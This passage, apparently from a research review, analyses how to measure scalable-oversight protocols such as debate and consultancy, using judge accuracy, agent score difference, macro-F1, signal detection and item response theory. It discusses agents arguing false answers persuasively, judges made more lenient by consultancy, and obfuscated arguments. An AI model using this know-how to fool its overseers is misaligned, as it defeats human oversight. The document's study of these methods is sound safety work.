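Direct answering is also a weak baseline when the debaters can quote from a text that the judge can't see. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that the problem is more general, because every protocol gives the judge some of the agent's information or intelligence, and it is not obvious how to adjust for the amount.

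One partial remedy is double consultancy, in which the judge reads a separate case for each answer. This gives the judge everything in a debate except the exchange between the debaters. According to *Confirmation bias*, Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found this the strongest baseline they tried. It may be hard to beat, since Elasky and colleagues found that rebuttals added almost nothing to a critic's opening statement.

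Roger's open consultancy raises a different problem, because Kenton and colleagues did not measure quite what he proposed. They scored the judge's verdict, whereas *Open consultancy* uses the judge's rating only to train the agent, so the oversight happens during training. When the system is in use, the developer takes whichever answer the trained agent picks, which is the same rule as OpenTrust.

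Roger illustrates the point with a judge who reads only Spanish and an agent that doesn't know this. The agent supports its answers with quotations in various languages. Suppose one quotation in ten is in Spanish. A judge watching a debate can then settle one question in ten and must guess the rest, for an accuracy of 55%, barely better than chance. The same judge is still good enough for training, because an agent trained to be convincing does best to argue for the truth every time, in case the judge understands the quotation, and so picks only correct answers.

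Michael replied that debate can have the same benefit, because winning debates can also train the agent's choice of answer. The fair comparison, he argued, is therefore between open consultancy and open debate. Roger agreed, and accepted assigned consultancy as a "debugging baseline" for people trying to make debate work. Both care about what the agent learns to argue for, which the judge's accuracy in a single test does not measure.

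### Scoring the agent instead of the judge

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose measuring the agent's incentive directly. They run the protocol twice on each question, once with the agent arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. Write p(true) for the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and p(false) for the probability the judge gives the false answer in the second. If the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gives its answer, it earns log p(true) for honesty and log p(false) for lying. The **agent score difference** is what it gains by being honest:

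agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

In the paper's example, the judge gives the agent's answer a probability of 0.8 when the agent is truthful and 0.6 when it lies. The rewards are −0.22 and −0.51, a difference of about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to one because they come from separate runs.

A judge who always trusts the agent has p(true) = p(false) = 1, so the difference is zero however honest the agent is. Under direct answering, the agent's argument has no effect, so p(false) is 1 − p(true) and the difference is the log-odds the judge gives the true answer. The same holds for a debate in which two copies of one model speak simultaneously, because the judge reads the same transcript whichever copy we treat as the agent. The agent score difference therefore measures the judge's own performance in these two cases, but not in consultancy.

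Accuracy can also vary widely with the agent, even when the judge stays the same. Suppose the judge in the example accepts any answer it considers more than 50% likely. It then accepts both the truth (0.8) and the falsehood (0.6), so accuracy is the share of questions on which the agent argues for the truth. That share is 50% if the experimenters assign sides at random, and 100% if the agent always takes the side with the higher reward. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also allow for agents that respond to the reward imperfectly. In their formula, the chance of arguing for the truth is e^(D/β) / (1 + e^(D/β)), where D is the agent score difference and a larger β means a weaker response. With β = 1, the agent in the example argues for the truth 57% of the time.

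This measure has its own flaw, because it doesn't show how accurate the judge is. A judge who believes the truthful agent with probability 0.08 and the liar with probability 0.06 also has a difference of 0.29, but would reject the truth almost every time. The agent has a reason to be honest, but the verdicts are worthless. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues therefore also report the judge's expected score, which weights the judge's performance in the two runs by how often the agent would choose each side.

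Their small experiment used 100 school mathematics problems, GPT-4o-mini as the only judge, and five agents: two Claude models, each with and without a calculator, and DeepSeek-V3 without one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote plausible wrong answers. They replaced the logarithm with a squared-error score to avoid taking the log of zero. With this score, the maximum difference is 2.

| Protocol | Average agent score difference |
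|---|---|
| Debate (four versions) | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct answering | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
| Consultancy (four versions) | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate ranked first, but it led direct answering by less than 0.2, a thin margin for 100 questions and one judge. Consultancy did far worse than a single argument without questions, and Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues conclude that talking with the agent makes a judge easier to manipulate. But a difference in instructions could also explain the result. The instructions told consultants that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct, while the single-argument agents got the debaters' instructions, which do not say this.

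More fundamentally, these agents lied only because the experimenters told them to. A model that plays a liar on request may be less persuasive than one that has learned to deceive. If so, the measured incentive for honesty is too high. The average may also hide rare failures. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggest looking at the questions with the lowest difference, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could do serious harm.

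### Counting both kinds of mistake

In proposer-critic debate, the agent defends only the solution it wrote, so there is no second run to compare. Elasky and colleagues use macro-F1 instead. They avoid accuracy because the share of correct solutions varied between settings and because some protocols, especially consultancy, make judges more inclined to agree with the agent. A judge who leaned towards the more common verdict would score well on accuracy.

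Elasky and colleagues' puzzle results with Claude Opus models show the problem. Opus 4.5 judged 119 solutions written by Opus 4.6, of which 72 were correct and 47 were wrong. The counts below follow from the reported error rates.

| | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions accepted | 47 | 69 | 71 |
| Correct solutions rejected | 25 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 19 | 33 | 22 |
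| Wrong solutions rejected | 28 | 14 | 25 |
| Accuracy | 63.0% | 69.7% | 80.7% |
| F1, correct solutions | 68.1 | 79.3 | 86.1 |
| F1, wrong solutions | 56.0 | 43.8 | 68.5 |
| Macro-F1 | 62.1 | 61.5 | 77.3 |

When the judge also read the agent's defence of its solution, accuracy rose by almost seven points, even though the judge accepted 33 of the 47 wrong solutions, up from 19. Accuracy rose because the judge nearly stopped rejecting correct solutions, which outnumbered the wrong ones.

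Macro-F1 did not rise. From these counts, the F1 score for wrong solutions under consultancy is 2 × 14 / (2 × 14 + 33 + 3), or 43.8 on a 100-point scale. Macro-F1 weights both classes equally, so the loss on wrong solutions cancels the gain on correct ones.

The choice of number matters for training. Elasky and colleagues point out that accepting a wrong solution reinforces the agent's flawed reasoning, while rejecting a correct one only withholds a reward.

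Macro-F1 still depends on the mix of correct and wrong solutions. A judge who gives the right verdict on 80% of correct solutions and 80% of wrong ones scores 80 if half the solutions are correct, but 74 if four fifths of them are. Elasky and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing protocols on the same solutions, but it remains when a score on puzzles is compared with a score on coding problems.

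### Telling right from wrong, and leaning towards yes

Reading the agent's defence may have made the consultancy judge better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, or it may only have made the judge more likely to call any solution correct. Signal detection theory provides a separate measure for each of these effects.

Signal detection theory assumes that each answer gives the judge some impression of being correct. Correct answers tend to give a stronger impression than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The judge accepts an answer when the impression exceeds some threshold. **Sensitivity**, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions from correct and wrong answers, in units of their spread. The **criterion**, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages.

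Both come from two acceptance rates. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), which applies the theory to 14 AI judges, treats a correct answer as the signal and acceptance as a "yes". The hit rate H is then the share of correct answers the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts. With this convention, the standard formulas, as *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives them, are

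d′ = z(H) − z(F) and c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)].

The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A judge who accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones has a sensitivity of zero. A negative criterion means the judge leans towards accepting.

Suppose an agent gives 1,000 answers and 800 are correct. A new protocol makes the judge more trusting but no better at spotting errors.

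| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted | 553 of 800 (69%) | 747 of 800 (93%) |
| Wrong answers accepted | 62 of 200 (31%) | 138 of 200 (69%) |
| Sensitivity | 1 | 1 |
| Criterion | 0 | −1 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 81% |

Accuracy rises by 12 points, to 81%, although sensitivity has not changed and the judge accepts more than twice as many wrong answers. The gain comes entirely from the mix of answers, 80% of which are correct. If only half had been correct, the same change would have lowered accuracy from 69% to 62%. The 81% is also barely better than the 80% the judge would score by always trusting the agent.

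The agent also has less incentive to tell the truth. If we treat the acceptance rates as the judge's probabilities, the agent score difference falls from 0.81 to 0.30, because a lie now succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

The Opus verdicts are a mixture. The figures below include a standard correction that adds half a verdict to each count to keep rates close to 100% from inflating the result.

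| | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.6 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| Criterion | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.0 |

Consultancy moved the criterion a long way towards acceptance, too far to be explained by chance. It may also have raised sensitivity, but with only 119 solutions, a rise from 0.6 to 1.1 could easily be chance. When a critic was added, the criterion stayed about the same and estimated sensitivity nearly doubled. Macro-F1 did not change under consultancy and rose substantially under debate, but it does not separate changes in a judge's discernment from changes in leniency.

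A protocol can also make judges too suspicious. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five AI judges check restaurant recommendations against a customer's requirements. Each recommendation either met every requirement or broke exactly one, and the judges could always see the review that revealed the problem. The experimenters varied whether each review named the restaurant it described and how much the judges were told about how the assistant had checked its work. The judges caught at least 99% of the errors whether they were given no account of this checking, a short one or a detailed one. But as the account became more detailed, the most susceptible judge went from rejecting 58% of the good recommendations to rejecting 96%. This judge would have looked excellent throughout on a test made up mostly of bad recommendations. Naming the restaurants made wrongful rejections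 much rarer but did not eliminate them.

The signal detection formulas above assume that the judge's impressions of correct and wrong answers are equally spread out. If they are not, moving the threshold alone can change the calculated sensitivity. Two acceptance rates are not enough to check this assumption, but confidence ratings help. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) explains that each level of confidence acts as a separate threshold, which lets researchers estimate the spreads. Researchers can also use the ratings to calculate the area under the ROC curve, which requires no assumption about the shape of the distributions. This area equals the chance that the judge is more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half.

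The design of some oversight experiments also limits what sensitivity can show. In a debate with assigned sides, the judge chooses between two answers rather than accepting or rejecting one, so the criterion as defined here does not apply. When the agent chooses its own answers, the correct and wrong ones come from different questions, so low sensitivity may reflect questions on which errors are unusually hard to see. The agent score difference avoids this problem by testing a correct and a wrong answer to the same question.

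The right measure depends on how the verdicts will be used. Someone who will act on them needs to know how often they are right, while a developer who will train a model on them has to check which behavior they reward.

| Measure | Question it answers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy | How often are the verdicts right, for this agent and these questions? | Whether the credit belongs to the judge or the agent |
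| Accuracy with sides assigned at random | How much do the arguments help when the agent's choice of side carries no information? | What happens when the agent chooses its own side |
| Agent score difference | Does the agent earn more by arguing for the truth than for a falsehood? | Whether the verdicts are right |
| Macro-F1 | How well does the judge handle correct and wrong solutions, with equal weight on each? | Whether a change comes from better judgement or from leniency |
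| Share of wrong answers accepted | How often would training reward a mistake? | How many correct answers the judge rejects |
| Sensitivity (d′) | How well does the judge tell correct answers from wrong ones? | Which kind of mistake is more common |
| Criterion (c) | How readily does the judge accept an answer? | Whether the accepted answers are correct |

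## How does question difficulty distort the comparison?

Any measure of a protocol's success depends on which questions are in the test. Judges already answer most easy questions correctly, so help can add little, and on very hard questions they may be guessing even with help. A protocol that gives the same help on every question can therefore seem to help a lot on one test and not at all on another.

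### The guessing floor

The Rasch model does not account for guessing. The three-parameter logistic model adds a guessing floor, c, below which accuracy does not fall. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) sets the floor at one divided by the number of options, which is 0.5 for two options and 0.25 for four.

The three-parameter model is standard in educational testing. Applying it to oversight requires one more term, δ (delta), for the protocol effect. With two options and a discrimination of 1, the chance of a correct verdict is then

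p = 0.5 + 0.5 × logistic(θ − b + δ),

where θ is the judge's ability, b is the item's difficulty and logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^−x). In other words, the judge works out the answer with probability logistic(θ − b + δ) and otherwise tosses a coin.

Suppose δ is 0 for direct answering and 1 for debate. The last column of the table gives the standard error of the gain if researchers test 200 different items under each protocol.

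| Ability minus difficulty | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with debate | Gain in points | Standard error in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (hard item) | 52.4% | 56.0% | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| −0.5 | 68.9% | 81.1% | 12.2 | 4.3 |
| 2 (easy item) | 94.0% | 97.6% | 3.6 | 2.0 |

Debate raises the judge's ability by the same amount in every row, but accuracy rises more than three times as much on the medium-difficulty items as on the hard or easy ones. The hard and easy items both show a gain of 3.6 points, which is less than one standard error on the hard items but almost two on the easy ones. The standard error is larger on the hard items because accuracy there is closer to 50%, where sampling error is greatest.

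Converting accuracies to log-odds solves the problem under the Rasch model, but not when accuracy has a floor of one half. The odds of a correct verdict are then 1 + 2e^(θ − b + δ). Debate multiplies these odds by 2.6 on the easy items, close to the 2.7 the Rasch model predicts, but by only 1.2 on the hard ones. An analyst who ignored the floor would conclude that debate hardly helps with hard questions.

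When the unaided judge scores at chance, we can't tell from accuracy how much a protocol helped, even if the gain is large. Khan and colleagues' AI judges, for instance, were right 48% of the time alone and 76% with debate. A judge four logits below the items' difficulty would score about 50% alone, and so would a judge ten logits below it. To reach 76%, debate would have had to add about four logits in the first case and ten in the second.

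The floor is also only right if judges guess when they don't know the answer. But some judges hold a false belief that leads them to the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues wrote their statements with such beliefs in mind, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored only 13% when they instructed it to hold them. The formula above can't give 13% at any ability or difficulty, so a model for these items would need a lower floor or a term for how tempting the wrong answer is.

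Ceilings cause similar trouble. *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?* (Zhang and Long, 2026) reanalysed SkillsBench, a benchmark of how much written instructions ("skills") help AI systems complete computing tasks. Each pairing of a system and a task had at most three runs with skills and three without. In 823 of the 1,421 pairings, every run without skills scored zero, so skills could not have lowered the score. In another 259, every run without skills had a perfect score, so skills could not have raised it. A later batch of runs with stronger models had more of these perfect baselines (20.5% against 13.6%) and a smaller average gain from skills (17.0 points against 22.0). The batches differed in other ways too, but a ceiling would produce this pattern even if skills were just as useful to the stronger models.

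### Item information

Difficulty also affects how much researchers can learn from each verdict. Item information measures how precisely a verdict on one item pins down the judge's ability. According to Tan (2024), in *Evaluating assessment via item response theory utilizing information function with R*, the information from separate items adds up if the verdicts are independent, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total. For an item with a discrimination of 1 and floor c, the information is

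((1 − p) / p) × ((p − c) / (1 − c))².

Without a floor, the information reduces to p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when the judge has an even chance of being right. A floor lowers the information because a correct verdict might be luck. It also moves the peak towards easier items. For a two-choice item, the formula in Chang and Ying (2009), *Nonlinear sequential designs for logistic item response theory models*, puts the peak at an ability 0.48 above the difficulty.

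| Answer format | Guessing floor | Most information per item | Accuracy at that point | Items needed for a standard error of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guessing | 0 | 0.25 | 50% | 100 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.155 | 68% | 162 |
| Two options | 0.5 | 0.090 | 81% | 278 |

A two-choice item therefore provides at most 36% of the information of an item with no guessing floor, so a test needs nearly three times as many two-choice items for the same precision, even when every item's difficulty is ideal for the judge. If the items are three logits too hard, the information per item falls to 0.002, and the same precision would take more than 12,000 items.

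Debate with assigned sides is easiest to run with two answers, so experimenters often accept the resulting loss of information. Kenton and colleagues reduced multiple-choice questions to two options by keeping the correct answer and a random wrong answer. For a four-option question, this cuts the maximum information by about 40%. It can also make the question easier, because random selection keeps the most tempting of the three wrong answers only a third of the time.

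To measure a protocol effect, researchers need items that are informative both with and without the protocol. If debate adds one logit, the best two-choice items are ones the judge gets right about 75% of the time unaided and about 87% of the time with debate. Items on which the unaided judge's accuracy is close to 50% are a poor choice unless the protocol effect is large, even though they leave the most room for improvement.

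Doubling an item's discrimination also quadruples its peak information. According to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), this advantage is much smaller when the item's difficulty is far from the respondent's ability, so a highly discriminating question provides little information about a judge for whom it is far too hard.

Adaptive testing can avoid such waste by picking each new item to suit the current estimate of ability. In simulations, Truong, Tu and colleagues used it to reduce the number of questions needed by up to 82% (*Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*). But if the choice of items depended on the verdicts under each protocol, the two protocols would get different items, and the comparison would depend on how well the researchers had estimated the items' difficulties.

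### Difficulty for whom?

An exam question has one difficulty, because the candidate has to solve it alone. In an oversight experiment, a question may be hard for the unaided judge, hard for the agent, or hard to settle by checking the agent's argument. A question can be hard in one of these ways and easy in another. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of prime factors, which are hard to find but trivial to check by multiplication.

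A protocol can help most on questions where the judge would fail alone, the agent knows the answer, and the judge can follow the argument. If the judge already knows the answer, the protocol can add little. If the agent doesn't know the answer, its argument may be wrong, and an opponent with the same gap in knowledge may not notice. If the judge can't follow the argument, it doesn't help that the agent is right. Kenton and colleagues' debates on formal logic came close to this last case.

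Zhou and colleagues measured some of these effects separately. They had 15 models attempt more than 4,000 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, and defined a problem's difficulty by the models' average success rate. Each model also acted as a verifier, accepting or rejecting solutions. Verifiers accepted correct solutions more often on easier problems, but problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how often they rejected wrong ones. That depended on which model wrote the solution, because stronger models' errors were harder to spot.

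The same judge can therefore look too harsh on a test of hard problems and too lenient when paired with a strong agent. In the puzzle results of Elasky and colleagues, Opus 4.5 rejected about a third of the correct solutions when it saw no arguments, which fits the pattern of excessive harshness on hard problems.

Some of the evidence for the common claim that checking is easier than solving is weaker than it looks. In Elasky and colleagues' pairings, models that solved 60% to 74% of problems were right 76% to 91% of the time when they checked solutions. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), models also scored higher at checking the steps of their own mathematical solutions than at writing correct ones. But a model could score as well at checking as at solving just by approving everything it had written. The higher scores show that the models caught some errors, but not that checking a given problem was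 easier than solving it.

How hard an argument is to check also depends on the protocol. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compared debate with a protocol in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the consultants, the weakest judges scored 6.3 points higher on average with this protocol than with debate, while two stronger groups scored 3.7 and 2.8 points lower. The paper attributes the weakest judges' gain to a consensus being easier for them to verify than two opposing cases. However, a weak judge could also score well without verifying anything, by accepting whatever the two stronger models agree on.

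An obfuscated argument breaks a false claim into many plausible steps, so an honest debater can tell that something is wrong but may be unable to say where. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) proves that a new protocol can guard against such arguments, but only for problems that are sufficiently stable (roughly, those where small errors in judging the steps do not change the answer). Problems outside this class might be no harder than others for the unaided judge, in which case a test that sorted questions only by the judge's solo accuracy would mix the two kinds.

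Separating the kinds of difficulty requires a design that changes one at a time. Kenton and colleagues used a set of graduate-level science questions in two versions, one of which gave the debaters an article explaining the answer. The article makes the debaters' task much easier and lets them quote from it, but the questions remain equally hard for the unaided judge. Elasky and colleagues had no such pair. Their puzzles were much harder than their coding problems and also used different models as agents, so they could not cleanly separate the critic's advantage over the judge from broader differences in capability.

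### Items chosen because a judge failed them

If we look for questions that call for oversight by running the judge alone and keeping the ones it gets wrong, we will also keep some that it missed by chance. Suppose a judge answers 1,000 two-choice questions. On 500 of them it has a 90% chance of being right, and on the other 500 it is guessing. It will miss about 50 of the first group and 250 of the second.

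If the judge answers those 300 failed questions again with no help, it will get about 45 of the first group and 125 of the second right. Its accuracy on these questions rises from 0% to 57%, although neither the judge nor the questions have changed. On the 700 questions it got right the first time, accuracy falls from 100% to about 76%. This is **regression to the mean**. Some of the failures were bad luck, and the judge is unlikely to be unlucky on all the same questions again. A researcher who gave the judge a debate before the second attempt could easily credit the debate with the improvement.

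Zhang and Long showed how large regression to the mean can be. They repeatedly split the runs for each pairing of a system and a task, using some to select pairings and holding out the rest to retest them. Among pairings selected because the system did well without skills, adding skills seemed to lower the score by 16.1 points. On the held-out runs, the loss was 0.5 points, with a 95% interval from a 4.0-point loss to a 3.1-point gain. Among pairings selected for an apparent loss, the loss shrank from 56.2 points to 9.9 on the held-out runs, with an interval that excluded zero. Regression to the mean therefore explained most of that loss, but probably not all of it.

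The same error can make a useless policy look good. Zhang and Long tested a rule that provided skills only when the system scored below 80% without them, much as a developer might hold a debate only on questions that the judge tends to get wrong. On the recorded runs, the rule beat always providing skills by 2.9 points. They then shuffled the labels marking which runs had used skills, which removes any real effect, and the rule appeared to gain 4.5 points. On held-out runs, the rule gained 0.1 points.

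The rule used the same lucky runs twice, first to decide whether to withhold the skills and then to score that decision. If a system succeeds 70% of the time with or without skills, it will succeed in all three unaided runs 34% of the time. In those cases, the rule withholds the skills and scores 100% instead of 70%, which adds about ten points to the average for that pairing.

Selecting hard questions does not by itself distort the comparison. Khan and colleagues used questions that most people had failed under time pressure, but they measured their judges' unaided accuracy separately instead of using those failures as the baseline. Counting changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right also reduces the distortion somewhat. If Carro and colleagues had looked only at people who started out wrong, consultancy would have seemed slightly better than debate.

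### Separating difficulty from the protocol effect

The surest way to avoid the selection trap is to choose items using one set of data and measure the effect on another. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026), a study of what changes when users switch from one commercial language model to another, screened eleven benchmarks before its main experiment. Three models answered 30 items from each benchmark ten times. A benchmark qualified if, on at least 35% of its items, one or more of the models was right between 10% and 90% of the time. Items that every model always gets right or always gets wrong can't reveal a change. The main results excluded the screening answers. An oversight experiment with two-choice items would need to raise the 10% limit, because a judge who only guesses would be right about 50% of the time and pass this screen.

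Using the same items under every protocol prevents one protocol from getting easier questions, but dropping failed runs can bring the imbalance back. If a protocol's transcripts are long and the model hits its output limit more often on hard problems, dropping those runs would leave that protocol with an easier set. Elasky and colleagues therefore compared protocols only on problems that had valid results under every protocol.

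Even in a paired comparison, the measured gain depends on the mix of items. Suppose two laboratories test the same judge and the same one-logit protocol on the items from the first table. One draws 80% of its items from the middle row and 20% from the easy row, and finds an average gain of 10.5 points. The other uses the opposite mix and finds a gain of 5.3 points. Both measurements are correct, but neither describes the protocol unless the item mix is also reported.

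Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the effect separately for easy, medium and hard items. The difficulty ratings have to come from data other than the baseline verdicts, such as other models' answers or a separate set of unaided attempts. They are also hard to estimate from only a handful of judges. If researchers sort items by the baseline verdicts themselves, regression to the mean will make even a useless protocol seem to help on the hard items and hurt on the easy ones. *Beyond the Mean* (2026) found this pattern when it compared versions of language models. Items with low initial accuracy mostly improved, and items with high initial accuracy mostly got worse. Regression to the mean did not explain all of the changes, because one family of models got worse in physics and another in law.

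As a further check, researchers can use Zhang and Long's shuffling test, in which they randomly swap the protocol labels within each item and repeat the whole analysis. Any average gain that remains must come from the analysis method.

If the gains are small on the easiest and hardest items and largest in between, as in the first table, a single protocol effect may be enough to explain them. A clear loss on the hardest items would rule that out, because a positive δ cannot lower accuracy. The protocol effect would then have to vary across items, which might mean that the arguments on the hardest items were too hard for the judge to check.

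## How does the judge's ability distort the comparison?

A protocol's measured gain depends on who judges as well as on which questions they judge. Elasky and colleagues showed this by replacing the judge in the pairing that had gained 14 points from debate on coding problems. In the original experiment, Qwen3.5-122B wrote the solutions, arguments and critiques, and the smaller Qwen3.5-35B judged them. In the rerun, the 122B model judged the same transcripts. Under open consultancy, the larger judge's macro-F1 was 80.5, compared with 69.2 for the smaller one. Under debate, the larger judge scored 83.7 and the smaller one 83.3. The gain from debate therefore fell from 14.0 points to 3.3.

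### Better judges and simpler instructions

Elasky and colleagues also varied the judge's instructions. The original prompt contained four instructions: to trace the code through an example, to treat the proposer's defence as biased, to reject a solution only if the judge could name an input on which the code fails, and to lean towards "correct" when in doubt. These sometimes seemed to backfire. In some debates where both sides agreed that a solution was correct, the judge accepted it after the critic's opening statement but rejected it after the full exchange. The judge had often made up a counterexample that contained arithmetic mistakes. Elasky and colleagues therefore removed all four instructions and ran both judges again. The table gives macro-F1 on a 0–100 scale.

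| Judge | Prompt | Solution alone | Open consultancy | Debate | Debate minus consultancy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | Original | 66.1 | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| 35B | Simpler | 74.6 | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 (4.5 to 10.3) |
| 122B | Original | 80.1 | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 (0.8 to 5.8) |
| 122B | Simpler | 78.8 | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 (−0.5 to 4.4) |

Upgrading the judge and simplifying the prompt have overlapping effects on the gain from debate. Upgrading the judge cuts the gain by 10.7 points under the original prompt and by 5.4 under the simpler one. After both changes, the remaining gain is 1.9 points, which could be due to chance.

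A judge's ability therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and the same prompt can help one model and hurt another. When Elasky and colleagues gave the simpler prompt to gpt-oss-20B, its macro-F1 fell from 77.7 to 75.3 under consultancy and from 78.7 to 73.2 under debate. Part of that loss came from formatting errors rather than worse judgement. Without the longer instructions, the model more often produced verdicts that the software could not read, and the share of readable verdicts in debates dropped from over 99% to 87%.

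For the original pairing, Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more robust estimate, because the harsher prompt had worsened the smaller judge's performance under consultancy. That is a good reason to prefer 7.3 to 14.0 for this judge, but not to prefer it to 3.3, which is the result for a different judge.

The debate scores probably stay so flat because of the critic. If a judge mostly adopts the critic's verdicts, as the judges in the successful pairings seem to have done, its debate score will be close to the critic's score regardless of its own ability. The gain from debate is then roughly the critic's score minus the judge's score without a critic, so a weak judge makes the protocol look good.

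### Is the difference real or an effect of the scale?

Statisticians say there is an interaction between protocol and judge when a protocol's effect differs between judges. Some interactions appear only because of the scale used to measure the outcome. Under the Rasch model, for example, a protocol that adds one logit for every judge can raise one judge's accuracy from 50% to 73% but a more able judge's only from 88% to 95%.

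In the results of Elasky and colleagues, the smaller judge still gains more from debate than the larger one after the scores are converted to logits. The conversion is only an illustration, because macro-F1 is not a probability. With the original prompt, the smaller judge's score rises from 0.81 logits under consultancy to 1.61 under debate, a gain of 0.80. The larger judge's score rises from 1.42 to 1.64, a gain of 0.22, so the smaller judge's gain is nearly four times as large. If the larger judge had also gained 0.80 logits, it would have scored about 90, well above its actual 83.7 (95% interval 80.9 to 86.4). Allowing for a guessing floor of 50 doesn't remove the difference, since the gains are then about 1.16 and 0.28.

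The log-odds scale does not remove this interaction, but some other scale would. The four scores, in order, are 69.2 (smaller judge, consultancy), 80.5 (larger judge, consultancy), 83.3 (smaller judge, debate) and 83.7 (larger judge, debate). Debate gives both judges the same gain if upgrading the judge adds the same amount under both protocols, so we need a scale on which the distance from 69.2 to 80.5 equals the distance from 83.3 to 83.7. These two intervals don't overlap, so we can shorten the first and lengthen the second without changing the order of the scores.

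The same method works for any two judges and two protocols, provided that one judge scores higher under both protocols and one protocol gives higher scores with both judges. The lowest of the four scores is then the weaker judge's under the worse protocol, and the highest is the stronger judge's under the better protocol. We can always stretch the scale between these two scores until both judges gain the same amount from the better protocol. Statisticians call a difference in gains that can be eliminated this way a removable interaction.

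If a protocol helps one judge and harms another, no rescaling that keeps the scores in order can turn the harm into help. Kenton and colleagues may have found such a reversal in 2024. On text tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone, while Gemini Pro 1.5 did worse. If both differences are real, this interaction does not depend on the choice of scale.

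Rescaling also cannot remove an interaction if the better judge has an advantage under one protocol and exactly none under the other, because equal scores stay equal on any scale. The rerun by Elasky and colleagues may be such a case, since the two debate scores differ by only 0.4 points, far less than their margins of error. On a scale that removed the interaction, those 0.4 points would have to equal the 11.3 points between the consultancy scores, and nothing about the task justifies that.

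Researchers therefore need to justify their choice of scale, ideally before seeing the results. For a developer who wants to know how many wrong solutions training would reward, differences in percentages are appropriate even if they vary with the judge. Someone who wants to predict the effect on a new judge needs a scale on which the effect is stable. The Rasch model gives a reason to try log-odds first, but researchers can't tell from two judges' average scores whether that choice was right, because some scale will make the two gains equal whenever the interaction is removable. To test the choice, they need more judges or data on how each judge did on each item.

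### Judges who already know the answer

Part of a judge's ability is knowledge of the subject. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues suggest that such knowledge contributed to Bowman and colleagues' finding that a model's help made people more accurate on exam questions. In the 399 assisted attempts that Recchia and colleagues analysed, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they did not. Each extra message was associated with a 7% reduction in the odds of a correct answer, and participants did best when they sent no messages.

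We would not expect this result if people were catching the model's errors by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues propose that participants answered the questions they knew and otherwise deferred to the model. That strategy can be more accurate than either the judge or the model alone, even without any oversight. Suppose a judge knows the answers to 40% of two-choice questions and guesses the rest, which gives 70% accuracy. The model is also right on 70% of questions, whether or not the judge knows the answer. If the judge defers whenever they don't know, accuracy rises to 40% + 0.7 × 60%, or 82%.

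The team's lead over the model comes entirely from questions that the judge knows and the model gets wrong. If the model improves to 95%, the team scores 97%, and the lead shrinks from 12 points to two. The lead disappears if a model that scores 70% correctly answers every question the judge knows. The strategy also makes help look more valuable for judges who know less. With the 70% model, a judge who knows nothing improves from 50% to 70%, while one who knows 80% of the answers improves from 90% to 94%.

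The evidence that Bowman's participants used this strategy is indirect, since nobody measured what they knew. Hard questions might also produce the same pattern by leading to both longer conversations and more mistakes. But two other results fit the idea that participants used the strategy. The pattern appeared again when Bowman's team repeated the exam task with a stronger model. It did not appear on the timed reading task, where participants had too little time to read the story and so could rarely have known the answer.

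*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. According to Recchia and colleagues, the same review found that teams typically beat both partners when the person was the better one, but fell short of the AI when the AI was better, which is the situation scalable oversight addresses.

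Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on subjects that participants were unlikely to know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine or surgery, and Lojban, an invented language. In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions before and after talking to GPT-3.5. The experimenters chose each person's questions so that the model, asked directly, answered three of the four correctly. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, significantly below the model's 75%.

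Half of the participants also read an argument for each answer before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but their improvement was not significantly larger. They did better on the questions that the model had got wrong, although Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison.

In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer although the model had first given the wrong one. Only one of these participants reported already knowing the answer. In 40 of the cases, the participant had drawn out a contradiction, pieced together the answer from the model's replies, or both. In another 20, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. The experiment therefore largely ruled out prior knowledge as an explanation. Participants did some real checking, but not enough to do better than simply deferring to the model.

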